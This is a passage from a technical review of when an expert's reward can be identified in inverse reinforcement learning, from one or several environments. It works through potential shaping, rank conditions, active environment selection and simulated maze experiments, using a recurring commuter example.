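The right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at most $e^{\gamma \max g}$. Therefore, in the state where $g$ is largest, $\max g \le \gamma \max g$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\max g$ can't be positive. By the same reasoning in the state where $g$ is smallest, $\min g$ can't be negative. So $g$ is zero everywhere and $V$ equals $v$.

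Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent values, which leaves $n$ unknowns, one per state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

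If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions the expert takes more often in state $s$. An entropy-regularized agent with this reward repeats the expert's old policy whatever the transition probabilities are. So the rewards that fit perfectly always include one that only produces imitation and has none of the benefits of transfer.

Economists knew of this problem before machine learning researchers did. They study it in dynamic discrete choice models, which estimate people's utilities from sequences of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the non-identification result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite environments to general state and action spaces. In these spaces, the expert's behavior also doesn't reveal changes to the reward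 in places the expert has no chance of visiting.

### Potential shaping

The rewards in Cao and colleagues' theorem are closely related to potential shaping, the same addition of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that can make a small error in the discount factor matter so much. The number $\Phi(s)$ is called the potential of state $s$. Along a trajectory, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

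so all trajectories from the same starting state change by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities.

The addition would be harmless if the observer recorded it as a function of the next state. But in Cao and colleagues' theorem, the reward depends on the state and action, so the observer has to average the addition over the next states, using the observed environment's transition probabilities. The resulting number stays the same when those probabilities change.

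The commuter shows the consequences. Give home a potential of 2 and the other states 0, and average over her original traffic:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Office, either action | 0 | 0 |
| Road, heading for home | −1 | 0.2 |
| Road, heading for the office | −1 | −1 |
| Home, staying | 1 | 0.6 |
| Home, leaving | 1 | −1 |

In the original traffic, the gaps between her Q-values are the same for both rewards, so the commuter would behave the same under either one, whether she acts optimally or noisily. The shaped reward moves part of the value of being at home to the drive there. It adds 1.2 for heading home, which is the discounted potential of 2 multiplied by the 0.75 chance of arriving.

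The roadworks reduce that chance to 0.2, so the correct addition would now be 0.32, but the shaped reward still adds 1.2. An agent that plans with this reward sets off from the office, with a calculated gain of 1.51. The commuter would stay, because setting off would lose her 0.44.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists exactly which changes to a reward are undetectable from each kind of data. The paper treats a source of data as a function of the reward. If two rewards produce the same data, an algorithm could return either, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that produce the same data give the same result for that purpose.

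The results for demonstrations in a single environment cover rewards that may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

| Data | Changes the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of a noisy expert | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Unlimited recordings of a noisy expert | The same, and any change to transitions that are out of reach |
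| Unlimited recordings of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states she visits |

The condition for the optimal expert means that we can choose any number as each state's value, then set the expected rewards so that each optimal action yields exactly that value and every other action yields less. All rewards built this way have the same optimal policies. The noisy expert leaves fewer possible rewards, because her mistakes depend on the reward and so carry information about it. Ng and Russell's expert leaves more than the table indicates, because she shows only one action per state and the others might be equally good.

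The last row allows almost any reward in states that an optimal expert never visits, as long as those rewards aren't high enough that she would have gone there.

Any reward that fits the data in the first two rows is good enough for planning in the same environment. It may not be good enough in a different one, because of what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. This changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. On her way home, the commuter gets −1 at each step on the road. Suppose she instead got 2 for remaining stuck and −2 for reaching home. Her expected reward in the original traffic would still be $0.25 \cdot 2 - 0.75 \cdot 2 = -1$. During the roadworks it would be $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 2 = 1.2$, and an agent with this reward would set off.

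The 1.2 could have been any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that whatever expected reward we choose for each state and action whose transition probabilities change, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and produces those values in the new environment. For each such state and action, the rewards for the next states must satisfy two linear equations, one for each environment. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution. If the new environment differs widely enough from the old, the data put essentially no restriction on how the learned reward behaves there.

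The theorem applies to any data that can be calculated from Q-values, including all the policies in the table. It requires rewards that depend on the next state, because redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action. The theorem therefore does not apply to Ng and Russell's formal problem, but a reward learned there can still fail to transfer, as the four-state example shows.

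### When one environment is enough

Restricting rewards to states also limits potential shaping. The averaged shaping term must be the same for every action in a state, so all those actions must lead to the same expected potential. Skalse and colleagues note that this condition usually leaves some freedom. For instance, a constant potential always meets it, but only adds a constant to the reward.

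Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for an entropy-regularized expert whose reward depends only on the state. The observer can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only solutions $u$ of

$$(P_a - P_b)\,u = 0 \qquad \text{for all actions } a \text{ and } b.$$

The commuter's environment satisfies this condition. Her two actions at the office lead to the office and the road, and her actions at home lead to the road and home, so $u$ must be equal at all three. Therefore, if the commuter is noisy, her reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows her $\alpha$ and discount factor, the observer can learn her reward from a single environment. The observer could then predict what she would do about the roadworks.

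The observer can even check the assumption. Write $L$ for the logarithm of how many times more often she heads for home than for the office in a given state. If her reward depends only on the state, the three values must satisfy

$$L(\text{road}) = L(\text{office}) + 0.75\,L(\text{home}).$$

If the frequencies don't fit this equation, the model is wrong somewhere.

In practice, an observer must see enough of her mistakes to use the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, her Q-values at home differ by about 2, so she goes out again roughly once in 500 million opportunities. Estimating that frequency would take a very long time, so the theorem is least useful for the most reliable experts.

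The four-state environment fails the condition. The two actions have different effects only in A, where they lead to B and C, so $u$ must be equal in B and C but can take any value in A and D. With $\alpha = 1$, a noisy expert with the true rewards goes left 52.5 per cent of the time, from which the observer can infer that C is worth exactly 0.1 less than B. That corrects the linear program's worst error. But the observer still learns nothing about D, and so can't tell whether to go to C or D in the new environment.

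In some environments, an agent never gets to choose between two things, so its behaviour cannot show which it prefers. For example, an animal might choose among feeding places every day and among dens every night. Adding $c$ to the reward of every feeding place and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every den would not change its choices, since each day leads to a night. Its behaviour can show which den it prefers, but not whether it prefers days to nights.

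Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can work out the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a shared constant, even when rewards depend on actions. They assume that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent starts in a known state and acts for a fixed number of steps. An entropy-regularized agent then chooses each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can infer the totals from these probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that the observer can also determine the reward of each action in each state.

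Recovering individual rewards from totals means solving a system of linear equations, one per trajectory, so the trajectories have to be varied enough. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the rewards are strongly identifiable over a long enough horizon exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. The animal with its days and nights fails this test because all its loops have an even length. An agent that can stay in the same state for a step passes, because that is a loop of length 1.

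This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem, which is about agents with no final step. On the last step before a deadline, an agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. An observer can compare these choices with earlier ones to separate immediate reward from the value of the future, which a single unchanging policy mixes together. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes, provided the observer knows any reward the agent gets at the end and the actions' effects vary enough.

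A deadline does not help identify the reward if all actions have the same effects. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. Even if one state were worth 10 more than all the others, the agent would choose at random, as it would if all states were worth the same.

Kim and colleagues use their theorem to advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they move through a maze with cheese, scents and traps. They recommend a maze that allows the mouse to stay still. But the theorem assumes that the mouse plans for a known end to the trial. If the mouse acts as though the trial will never end, and its rewards may depend on its actions, one number per state remains undetermined however the neuroscientist arranges the walls.

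## How many environments are enough, and which ones?

Every environment in which the observer watches the expert has its own feasible set, and the true reward lies in all of them. The rewards that explain all the behaviour are therefore those in the intersection, which Amin and Singh write as

$$K(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{(E,\pi)\in\mathcal{E}} K(E,\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the list of environments with the policy observed in each, and $K(E,\pi)$ is the feasible set for one of them. The intersection of these sets is also a convex polytope, so linear programming still works. Adding an environment can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, and the intersection always contains the constant rewards.

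Some environments narrow the range of possible rewards more than others. Before the roadworks, the commuter's road reward could lie anywhere between −3 and 1. The roadworks that cut her chance of getting home to 0.2 narrowed that range to between −1.25 and −0.8. Milder roadworks that cut her chance to 0.5 would have narrowed it only to between −2 and 1, so observing her under those as well would rule out nothing more.

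If the observer has recordings instead of full policies, it must consider every way to fill in the missing actions. The feasible set for an environment is then a union of polytopes, one for each completed policy, and need not be convex.

### The linear program with several environments

Ng and Russell's program extends naturally to the intersection. Amin and Singh maximize

$$\sum_{s}\ \min_{i,\; a\neq\pi^i(s)} \big(P^i_{\pi^i}(s)-P^i_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P^i_{\pi^i})^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

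over all rewards in $K(\mathcal{E})$, where $i$ runs over the environments. For each state, the minimum now picks out the expert's narrowest margin over any alternative in any environment. They also considered adding up the margins from all the environments, but this gives the objective a new term for every state each time an environment is added, and they expected the program to become intractable. With the minimum, only the number of constraints grows.

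Ratliff and colleagues had already trained on several maps at once in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). Cao and colleagues note that Ratliff's group explicitly did not try to recover the true reward. They wanted to plan well, and any reward that produces good routes is enough for that.

In the four-state example, the expert chooses B over C in the original environment and C over D in a second one. The two choices together mean $R(B)\ge R(C)\ge R(D)$, and the program maximizes

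$$\min\{2R(B)-2R(C),\; 2R(C)-2R(D)\} - \lambda\big(|R(A)|+|R(B)|+|R(C)|+|R(D)|\big).$$

For any positive $\lambda$ below 1, the solution is 0 for A and C, 1 for B and −1 for D. Above 1, the program returns zero everywhere. With one environment this threshold was 2, so for a user who had settled on $\lambda = 1.5$, adding good data would reduce the whole estimate to zero.

The program now ranks B, C and D correctly, and an agent that plans with the learned reward no longer goes to D when it could go to C. But the program places C exactly halfway between B and D, because moving it towards either one would shrink the smaller margin. On a scale where D is 0 and B is 1, C gets a value of 0.5, while its true value is 0.9. The error matters when an environment involves chance. If an action leads to B with probability 0.7 and otherwise to D, its expected value is 0.7, so an agent with the learned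 reward prefers it to going to C, even though C is actually worth more.

### Locating a reward by halving

That last environment can also be used to correct the error. Suppose left leads from A to B with probability $p$ and to D otherwise, while right leads to C. The expert goes right if $R(C)$ is at least $p\,R(B)+(1-p)\,R(D)$, which on the scale from 0 to 1 means $R(C)$ is at least $p$. The observer can repeatedly set $p$ to the midpoint of the remaining range for $R(C)$ and keep the half that agrees with the expert's choice.

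| Chance of B in the lottery | Expert's choice | Remaining range for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | C | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | C | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | lottery | 0.875 to 0.9375 |
| 0.9063 | lottery | 0.875 to 0.9063 |
| 0.8906 | C | 0.8906 to 0.9063 |
| 0.8984 | C | 0.8984 to 0.9063 |

After seven lotteries, the range is less than 0.01 wide. In each lottery, the expert reveals only which of two options it prefers, so all the precision comes from the choice of environments.

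Amin and Singh turn this idea into a general algorithm for an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities. The algorithm first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states and, in each state, lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. An optimal agent ends up in the better one. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and about $\log_2 d$ experiments find it among $d$ states. The same procedure finds the worst.

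The experimenter then makes the best and worst states absorbing. In every other state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other is a lottery between the best state and the worst. The observer sees the agent's choice in every state, so the experimenter can run the halving for all states at once, with separate odds for each. The total number of environments is $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ for an error of at most $\epsilon$ in any state, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. For an error of 0.01, this is about 21 environments for 100 states and about 47 for a million.

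The count is low partly because the observer sees a full policy in each environment. A full policy contains a decision for every state, so 21 policies for 100 states contain 2,100 decisions. An observer with recordings instead would need at least one recording starting from each state in each environment.

The method also depends on an expert who makes no mistakes. Suppose the expert in the table is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. It would choose the first lottery over C about 40 per cent of the time. If it does, the search discards everything above 0.5, and the estimate ends up just below 0.5 even if every later answer is correct. Repeating each question guards against this, but the number of repetitions needed grows as the lottery's value approaches that of C.

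Amin and Singh acknowledge that it is unrealistic to suppose an experimenter can change an agent's environment arbitrarily. A psychologist can add walls to a maze, but can't build a maze in which a single step takes the mouse from a bottom corner to a top corner. The theorem proves that the ambiguity comes from watching one environment and that other environments can remove it, but it doesn't establish whether the environments available to an observer will do so.

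### Choosing from a limited set

When only some environments are available, trying all of them would yield everything there is to learn, but each experiment costs time. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. At each step, the observer picks the environment that is sure to rule out the most, however the expert turns out to behave:

$$E_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{E}\ \min_{R\in K,\ \pi\in \mathrm{OPT}(E,R)} \Big[\mathrm{Vol}(K)-\mathrm{Vol}\big(K\cap K(E,\pi)\big)\Big].$$

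Here $K$ is the current feasible set and Vol denotes volume. The minimum is over all policies the observer might still see, given what is already known.

The commuter's case has only one unknown, so volume is the length of an interval. After the observer has watched her in her original traffic, that length is 4. Suppose the observer can then watch her in one of three other traffic conditions.

| Chance of getting home | Road reward if she sets off | If she stays, but would carry on home from the road | If she would turn back on the road | Length certain to go |
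|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 to 1 | −3 to −2 | – | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 to 1 | −1.25 to −0.8 | −3 to −1.25 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | −0.2 to 1 | −0.26 to −0.2 | −3 to −0.26 | 1.26 |

The rule chooses the roadworks with a chance of 0.2, because they divide the range most evenly. In lighter traffic she would probably set off whatever her reward, and in near-gridlock she would probably turn back. Her behaviour in the roadworks leaves a range of only 0.45, so this observer does much better than the guarantee.

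The rule comes with a bound. Let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the volume that the best possible strategy can be sure of ruling out in $n$ experiments. The greedy rule rules out at least $\mathrm{OPT}_n-\epsilon$ if it has

$$B = n\,\ln\frac{\mathrm{OPT}_n}{\epsilon}$$

experiments. The proof relies on diminishing returns, or submodularity: an environment rules out at most as much late in the sequence as it would have done earlier. Each greedy choice then closes at least a fraction $1/n$ of the remaining gap to $\mathrm{OPT}_n$, and the gap shrinks exponentially. To get within 1 per cent of what the best strategy can guarantee with 5 experiments, the greedy rule needs about 23.

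The rule has two weaknesses. First, nobody can compute it exactly in most problems, so Amin and Singh approximate it with random samples of environments and rewards. Second, volume is an imperfect measure of ignorance. With 100 states, halving the range of the reward in seven of them removes more than 99 per cent of the volume but teaches the observer nothing about the other 93. The small remaining volume doesn't help if a new environment depends on one of those. The rule does allow a different weighting of rewards, so an observer with good prior knowledge can direct the experiments better.

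*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses greedy selection to help a teacher who already knows the reward convey it with little effort. Its algorithm first picks environments whose constraints on the reward complement one another, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, a correction or an emergency stop. If the teacher is perfectly rational, each of these amounts to one or more linear inequalities on the feature weights, so constraints from different kinds of feedback and different environments can jointly define one feasible set. Because the teacher can work out in advance what each environment will reveal, it doesn't have to prepare for the least informative answer, as Amin and Singh's observer does.

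### When two environments are enough

With an entropy-regularized expert, two environments can be enough. One determines the reward except for the value function $V$, and in a second, the same reward has to satisfy the same kind of equation with a different value function. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives, for every state and action,

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi^2(a\mid s)}{\pi^1(a\mid s)} = \Big[V^1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P^1_a(s,s')V^1(s')\Big]-\Big[V^2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P^2_a(s,s')V^2(s')\Big].$$

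The observer knows the left-hand side, so with $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments are value-distinguishing, meaning that the two brackets are equal for every state and action only when both value functions are constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check directly. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

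$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent equations it represents. It can't reach $2n$ here, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policies.

The commuter's original traffic and the roadworks fail this test because the rank is 4 and would have to be 5. The two environments differ only in what happens when she heads for home on the road, so the second adds no information about the value of getting back to the office. If her reward may depend on her action, the observer can add $c$ to the reward for setting off from the office, $0.2c$ to the reward for staying there and $-0.8c$ to the reward for turning back on the road, and her behaviour stays the same in both environments for any $c$. If the roadworks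 also affected turning round, so that she got back to the office only half the time and otherwise stayed on the road, the rank would be 5 and two environments would be enough.

The discount factor is part of the environment, so two experts with the same rewards who differ only in patience also count as a pair. Rolland and colleagues show that such a pair identifies the reward if and only if one environment would be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. The commuter's environment meets that condition, so watching a second commuter in the same traffic, with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, would reveal more than watching the first one in the roadworks. However, it would be hard to find such a person and to know both discount factors. An experimenter could instead end the trial at each step with a known probability, which gives the subject reason to discount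 the future more heavily.

### Transfer without identification

An observer does not need to identify the reward fully to predict behaviour in one particular new environment. The undetermined $c$ in the commuter's rewards makes no difference if the new traffic changes only the chance of getting home. It matters if turning round becomes harder, because the correct adjustment for turning back is then $-0.4c$, while the learned reward still contains $-0.8c$.

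Rolland and colleagues give a general test for this, which compares the rank of the matrix for the two observed environments with the rank of the corresponding matrix for all three. A reward learned from the two is sure to give an optimal policy in the third if and only if the rank rises by exactly $n$. The values in the third environment are $n$ new unknowns, and a rise of $n$ means that the added equations only determine those values. A larger rise means that observing the expert there would have narrowed down the reward further. For the commuter, the rank rises from 4 to 7 when the new environment has a different chance of getting home, and from 4 to 8 when turning round becomes harder.

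An observer can use the test to determine whether a reward will transfer to a new environment, without having to watch the expert there. But the test requires the new environment's transition probabilities, which someone collecting demonstrations today may not have.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward if the problem has an exogenous variable. Such a variable, like weather, customer demand or stock prices, changes over time without being influenced by the agent or the rest of the state. Suppose the commuter enjoys sunshine wherever she is. Adding 5 to the reward of every state on sunny days doesn't change what she does, since she can't make the sun shine. Moving her to a different climate doesn't reveal this preference either, as long as she can't affect the weather there.

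This ambiguity doesn't affect our predictions of what she does about traffic. It would matter if she had to choose between a job in Seattle and one in Phoenix, because her choice would then affect how much sunshine she gets. An economist has the same problem when trying to learn how a firm values a boom, rather than what the firm does during one.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of $d$ known features can solve this problem. The features add equations to the matrix, whose rank must then be $2n+d-1$. If no combination of the features is constant, the required rank is $2n+d$, and the observer can recover the weights exactly, without the usual free constant. These results hold only if the features can express the true reward.

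### Enough in theory, enough in practice

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the policies and transition probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that when these are estimated, the equations also have to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data produce only small errors in the solution. If the roadworks had cut the chance of getting home from 0.75 to 0.74 instead of to 0.2, the matrix would have the same rank, but errors in the measured frequencies would have 55 times as much effect on the estimated difference in value between home and the road.

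Small errors in the transition probabilities can also make a deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank test with a threshold on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. A singular value of zero marks a direction that the equations do not constrain. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, identifiability is certain when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.8, the threshold is $1.6\epsilon$.

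Even a well-chosen pair of environments can require many demonstrations. In the four-state example, a noisy expert with $\alpha=1$ goes to B 52.5 per cent of the time in the original environment, and chooses C over D 71.1 per cent of the time in the second. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer can infer from these two frequencies that C is 0.9 of the way from D to B, without using any lotteries. To estimate that position with a standard error of 0.01, the observer needs about 33,000 choices in each environment. With the perfectly optimal expert, the observer needed one choice in each of seven lotteries. A result that reduces the number of environments needed may increase the number of demonstrations needed, and vice versa.

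### When the observer doesn't choose

A machine that works for someone usually can't arrange her life as a series of experiments. Amin and colleagues' work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning covers a machine that faces a sequence of tasks and knows the task-specific part of the person's reward, but not the part that is constant across tasks, $\theta$.

If the machine can choose the tasks, it needs only $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. The environment can stay the same throughout. In every state, one action stays put and the other leads to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The machine varies the task reward, which adds to or subtracts from $\theta$ in each state, and observes where the person stays. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values of $\theta$ in every state at once. The machine doesn't need to find the best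 and worst states first, because the task rewards already provide a scale. For the same reason, this method leaves only an additive constant undetermined, while the lotteries also leave the units undetermined.

In the more realistic version, nature chooses the tasks, and its choices may be the worst possible. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If that policy would be worse for the person than her own best policy by more than $\epsilon$, she demonstrates what she wanted, and the proposal counts as a mistake.

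1. Keep an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every $\theta$ still possible.
2. In each task, act as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the true $\theta$.
3. After a mistake, discard the half of the ellipsoid in which the machine's policy would have been better than the person's.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid, and continue.

With $d$ unknown rewards, every mistake reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink for ever, because the algorithm never discards a reward within $\epsilon/2$ of the true one. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

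$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

which is $O(d^2\log(d/\epsilon))$. For a slightly more general problem, they prove that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that the machine will identify $\theta$. If the task is the same every day, the machine learns to do it after one demonstration and may never learn anything else about $\theta$. The guarantee also doesn't restrict when mistakes happen. A machine can work for years without a mistake and then make one on the first task that involves a reward that hadn't mattered before. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 100 mistakes for four states but about 119,000 for 100 states, so for most purposes it is reassuring only if each mistake does little harm.

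The person also has to notice when the machine's policy is bad. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy shouldn't count as a mistake if she fails to see that it is suboptimal. That seems right for matters of taste. It is less convincing for a policy whose damage shows only later, and she would give no demonstration from which the machine could learn to correct it.

### What more demonstrations can fix

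In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose environments when demonstrations are noisy. In each round, the observer can pick one environment from a fixed, finite set and ask an entropy-regularized expert for $m$ demonstrations in it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer succeeds if a policy planned with the learned reward does nearly as well as the expert's in every environment in the set.

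Their method measures how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's policy there would respond to a small change in the weights. The policy wouldn't respond at all to changes in some directions, so demonstrations in that environment reveal nothing about those directions. The algorithm first visits all the environments in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the search. In each later round, it collects demonstrations from the environment with the greatest potential information gain relative to the data it already has. This favors environments that are informative about directions earlier rounds left uncertain.

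They prove that after $n$ rounds, the worst loss in the available environments is proportional to $1/(nm)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The error in the weights shrinks only as one over the square root of the amount of data, as statistical errors usually do. The loss falls faster because, close to the true reward, it is proportional to the square of that error.

The rate depends only on the number of directions in which the environments can reveal the weights, not on how many environments are available. If one environment in a hundred is informative and the others repeat one another, an observer who keeps cycling through them learns little or nothing new from 99 per cent of the demonstrations. Choosing between environments helps less when they are all about equally informative.

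The theorem applies only if the initial tour is long enough and takes up no more than half of the rounds. The required length depends on the unknown reward, so an observer can't calculate exactly when to switch. The known bound also grows steeply with the length of the demonstrations. Villin and colleagues consider it conservative, but as it stands, the guarantee is weakest for an observer who can collect only a few demonstrations. They also assume that the observer knows how noisy the expert is. If that assumption is wrong, the loss has an additional term proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum.

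For an environment outside the set, the loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm} \;+\; g_\perp B_\theta^2.$$

In the first part, $d_U$ is the number of directions that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The second part is a bias containing neither $n$ nor $m$. The factor $g_\perp$ measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no available environment reveals, and $B_\theta$ is the assumed limit on the length of the weight vector.

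Suppose the only environments available in the four-state example are variants in which A leads to B or C with different odds. Enough demonstrations across all of them would determine the difference between the rewards of B and C to any accuracy, but D's reward could still be anything within the bound. In a new environment where left leads to D, a planner might choose D when it is the worst state or avoid it when it is the best. More demonstrations in the original environments would not help, but even one in an environment where the expert can reach D would provide some evidence about D's reward.

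## What have experiments with one and several environments found?

Three studies compare rewards learned by watching an expert in one environment with rewards learned in several. All three use simulated experts, because measuring the error in a learned reward requires knowing the true one. Only Amin and Singh tested Ng and Russell's linear program. The later two learn the reward in other ways, so they are evidence about what one can learn from a single environment, not about the program.

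### The maximum-margin program in mazes

Amin and Singh placed an agent in a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. In each simulation, one random square had a reward of 10, five others had a reward of 1, and the remaining 94 had none. The discount factor was 0.8. The observer had to find the six squares and work out that five were worth a tenth as much as the best one. Amin and Singh scored each estimate by its largest error in any square and averaged the scores over 20 simulations.

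For the single-environment test, they generated 100 random mazes and ran Ng and Russell's program in each with ten values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 10, giving it the expert's action in every square. They reported only the best combination of maze and $\lambda$, which could not have been identified without knowing the true reward. (They count 1,300 combinations, although the settings they list make 1,000.) Even with this advantage, the average error was above 5. An observer who ignored the expert and guessed 5 for every square would have had an error of 5.

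The measure is strict, since one bad square out of 100 is enough for a high error, even though such an estimate might still produce good plans in many mazes. It also counts differences in scale and zero point, which can't be inferred from behaviour. But the errors for several mazes were calculated with the same measure, and they were far lower.

The discount factor helps explain why we can learn so little from one maze. If moves never fail, an expert on a square worth 1 can stay there for a future reward of 4, or walk $n$ steps to the best square for $50 \cdot 0.8^n$. It leaves if the walk takes fewer than 12 steps. In an open grid, the expert heads for the best square from almost everywhere, and the smaller rewards mostly affect which of several equally short routes it takes. A square five steps from the best one could be worth up to about 4, and the expert would still leave it.

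Amin and Singh then let the observer watch the agent in a series of mazes and used the version of the program for several environments, with $\lambda = 0.5$. They tried two ways of drawing mazes at random. One included each possible wall with probability 0.5, so the mazes tended to be about half full. The other varied the density of walls by row and column, so a whole row could be nearly open. They compared both with their greedy rule, which they approximated in each round with ten candidate mazes and 1,000 sampled rewards.

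| Mazes observed | Average of the largest error |
|---|---|
| One, with the best maze and $\lambda$ picked afterwards | above 5 |
| 25 at random, by the better of the two methods | 0.97 |
| 16 chosen by the greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 chosen by the greedy rule | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came from using many mazes, however they were chosen. Choosing them well mattered more in later rounds, when the random methods seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that the observer had by then learned all it could from typical random mazes, whereas the greedy rule kept finding mazes that added information.

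An error of 0.27 on a scale of 10 is close to what the unrestricted lotteries could guarantee with about 20 environments, even though this experimenter could only build walls. But the test conditions were favourable. The observer saw the agent's full policy, so it had 2,500 decisions to learn from across 25 mazes. The true reward was also zero in most squares, as in Ng and Russell's own gridworld, and the penalty favours such rewards.

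The choice of $\lambda$ hardly mattered as long as it was well below 1. The program for several mazes began to return a reward of zero everywhere when $\lambda$ was near 1. Seven of the ten values of $\lambda$ in the single-maze test were 1 or higher, so some combinations with those values may have produced only zero rewards. Zero rewards don't explain the poor single-maze result, because the search also included three smaller values and Amin and Singh reported the best result.

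### Goals the expert never visits

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared chosen, random and fixed environments when the observer sees recordings of behaviour instead of full policies. Their rule picks the environment in which a policy based on the observer's current beliefs would fall furthest short of the best policy, on average over the rewards that are still plausible. An environment where no policy can do well is a poor choice, because even the best policy would do little better there.

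The first task was a maze with three goal squares worth 1 and several strips of lava worth −1 per square. The observer could move obstacles, but not the goals or the lava. It saw two recordings in each of three rounds and estimated the reward with a Bayesian method that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert.

In the fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest of the three goals, so the estimate missed the other two. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and some random mazes trapped the expert. With chosen mazes, the observer found all three goals and every strip of lava. In a second layout, chosen mazes revealed all three goals but only some of the lava, while the fixed and random mazes revealed one goal. Random mazes had still not revealed all three after eight rounds, even though Kleine Buening and colleagues had by then ruled out obstacles near the start that could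 trap the expert.

These mazes are illustrations and don't show how often random obstacles would have worked. To measure average performance, Kleine Buening and colleagues generated five random problems with 50 states and 4 actions, in which the observer saw one recording in each of ten rounds. They then tested the learned rewards in 500 environments that differed from the original by a limited amount. Chosen environments gave the smallest loss in every round. All three methods did worse as the test environments moved further from the original. Chosen environments were slightly better even for planning in the original environment, where the fixed observer had seen all its recordings. Changing the environment can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, even when the learned reward will only be used in the original environment.

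### Continuous control

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested larger tasks with continuous states. In one, an agent moves around a maze and collects up to three targets in any order. In the others, a jointed body learns to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task, they made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and features of the body.

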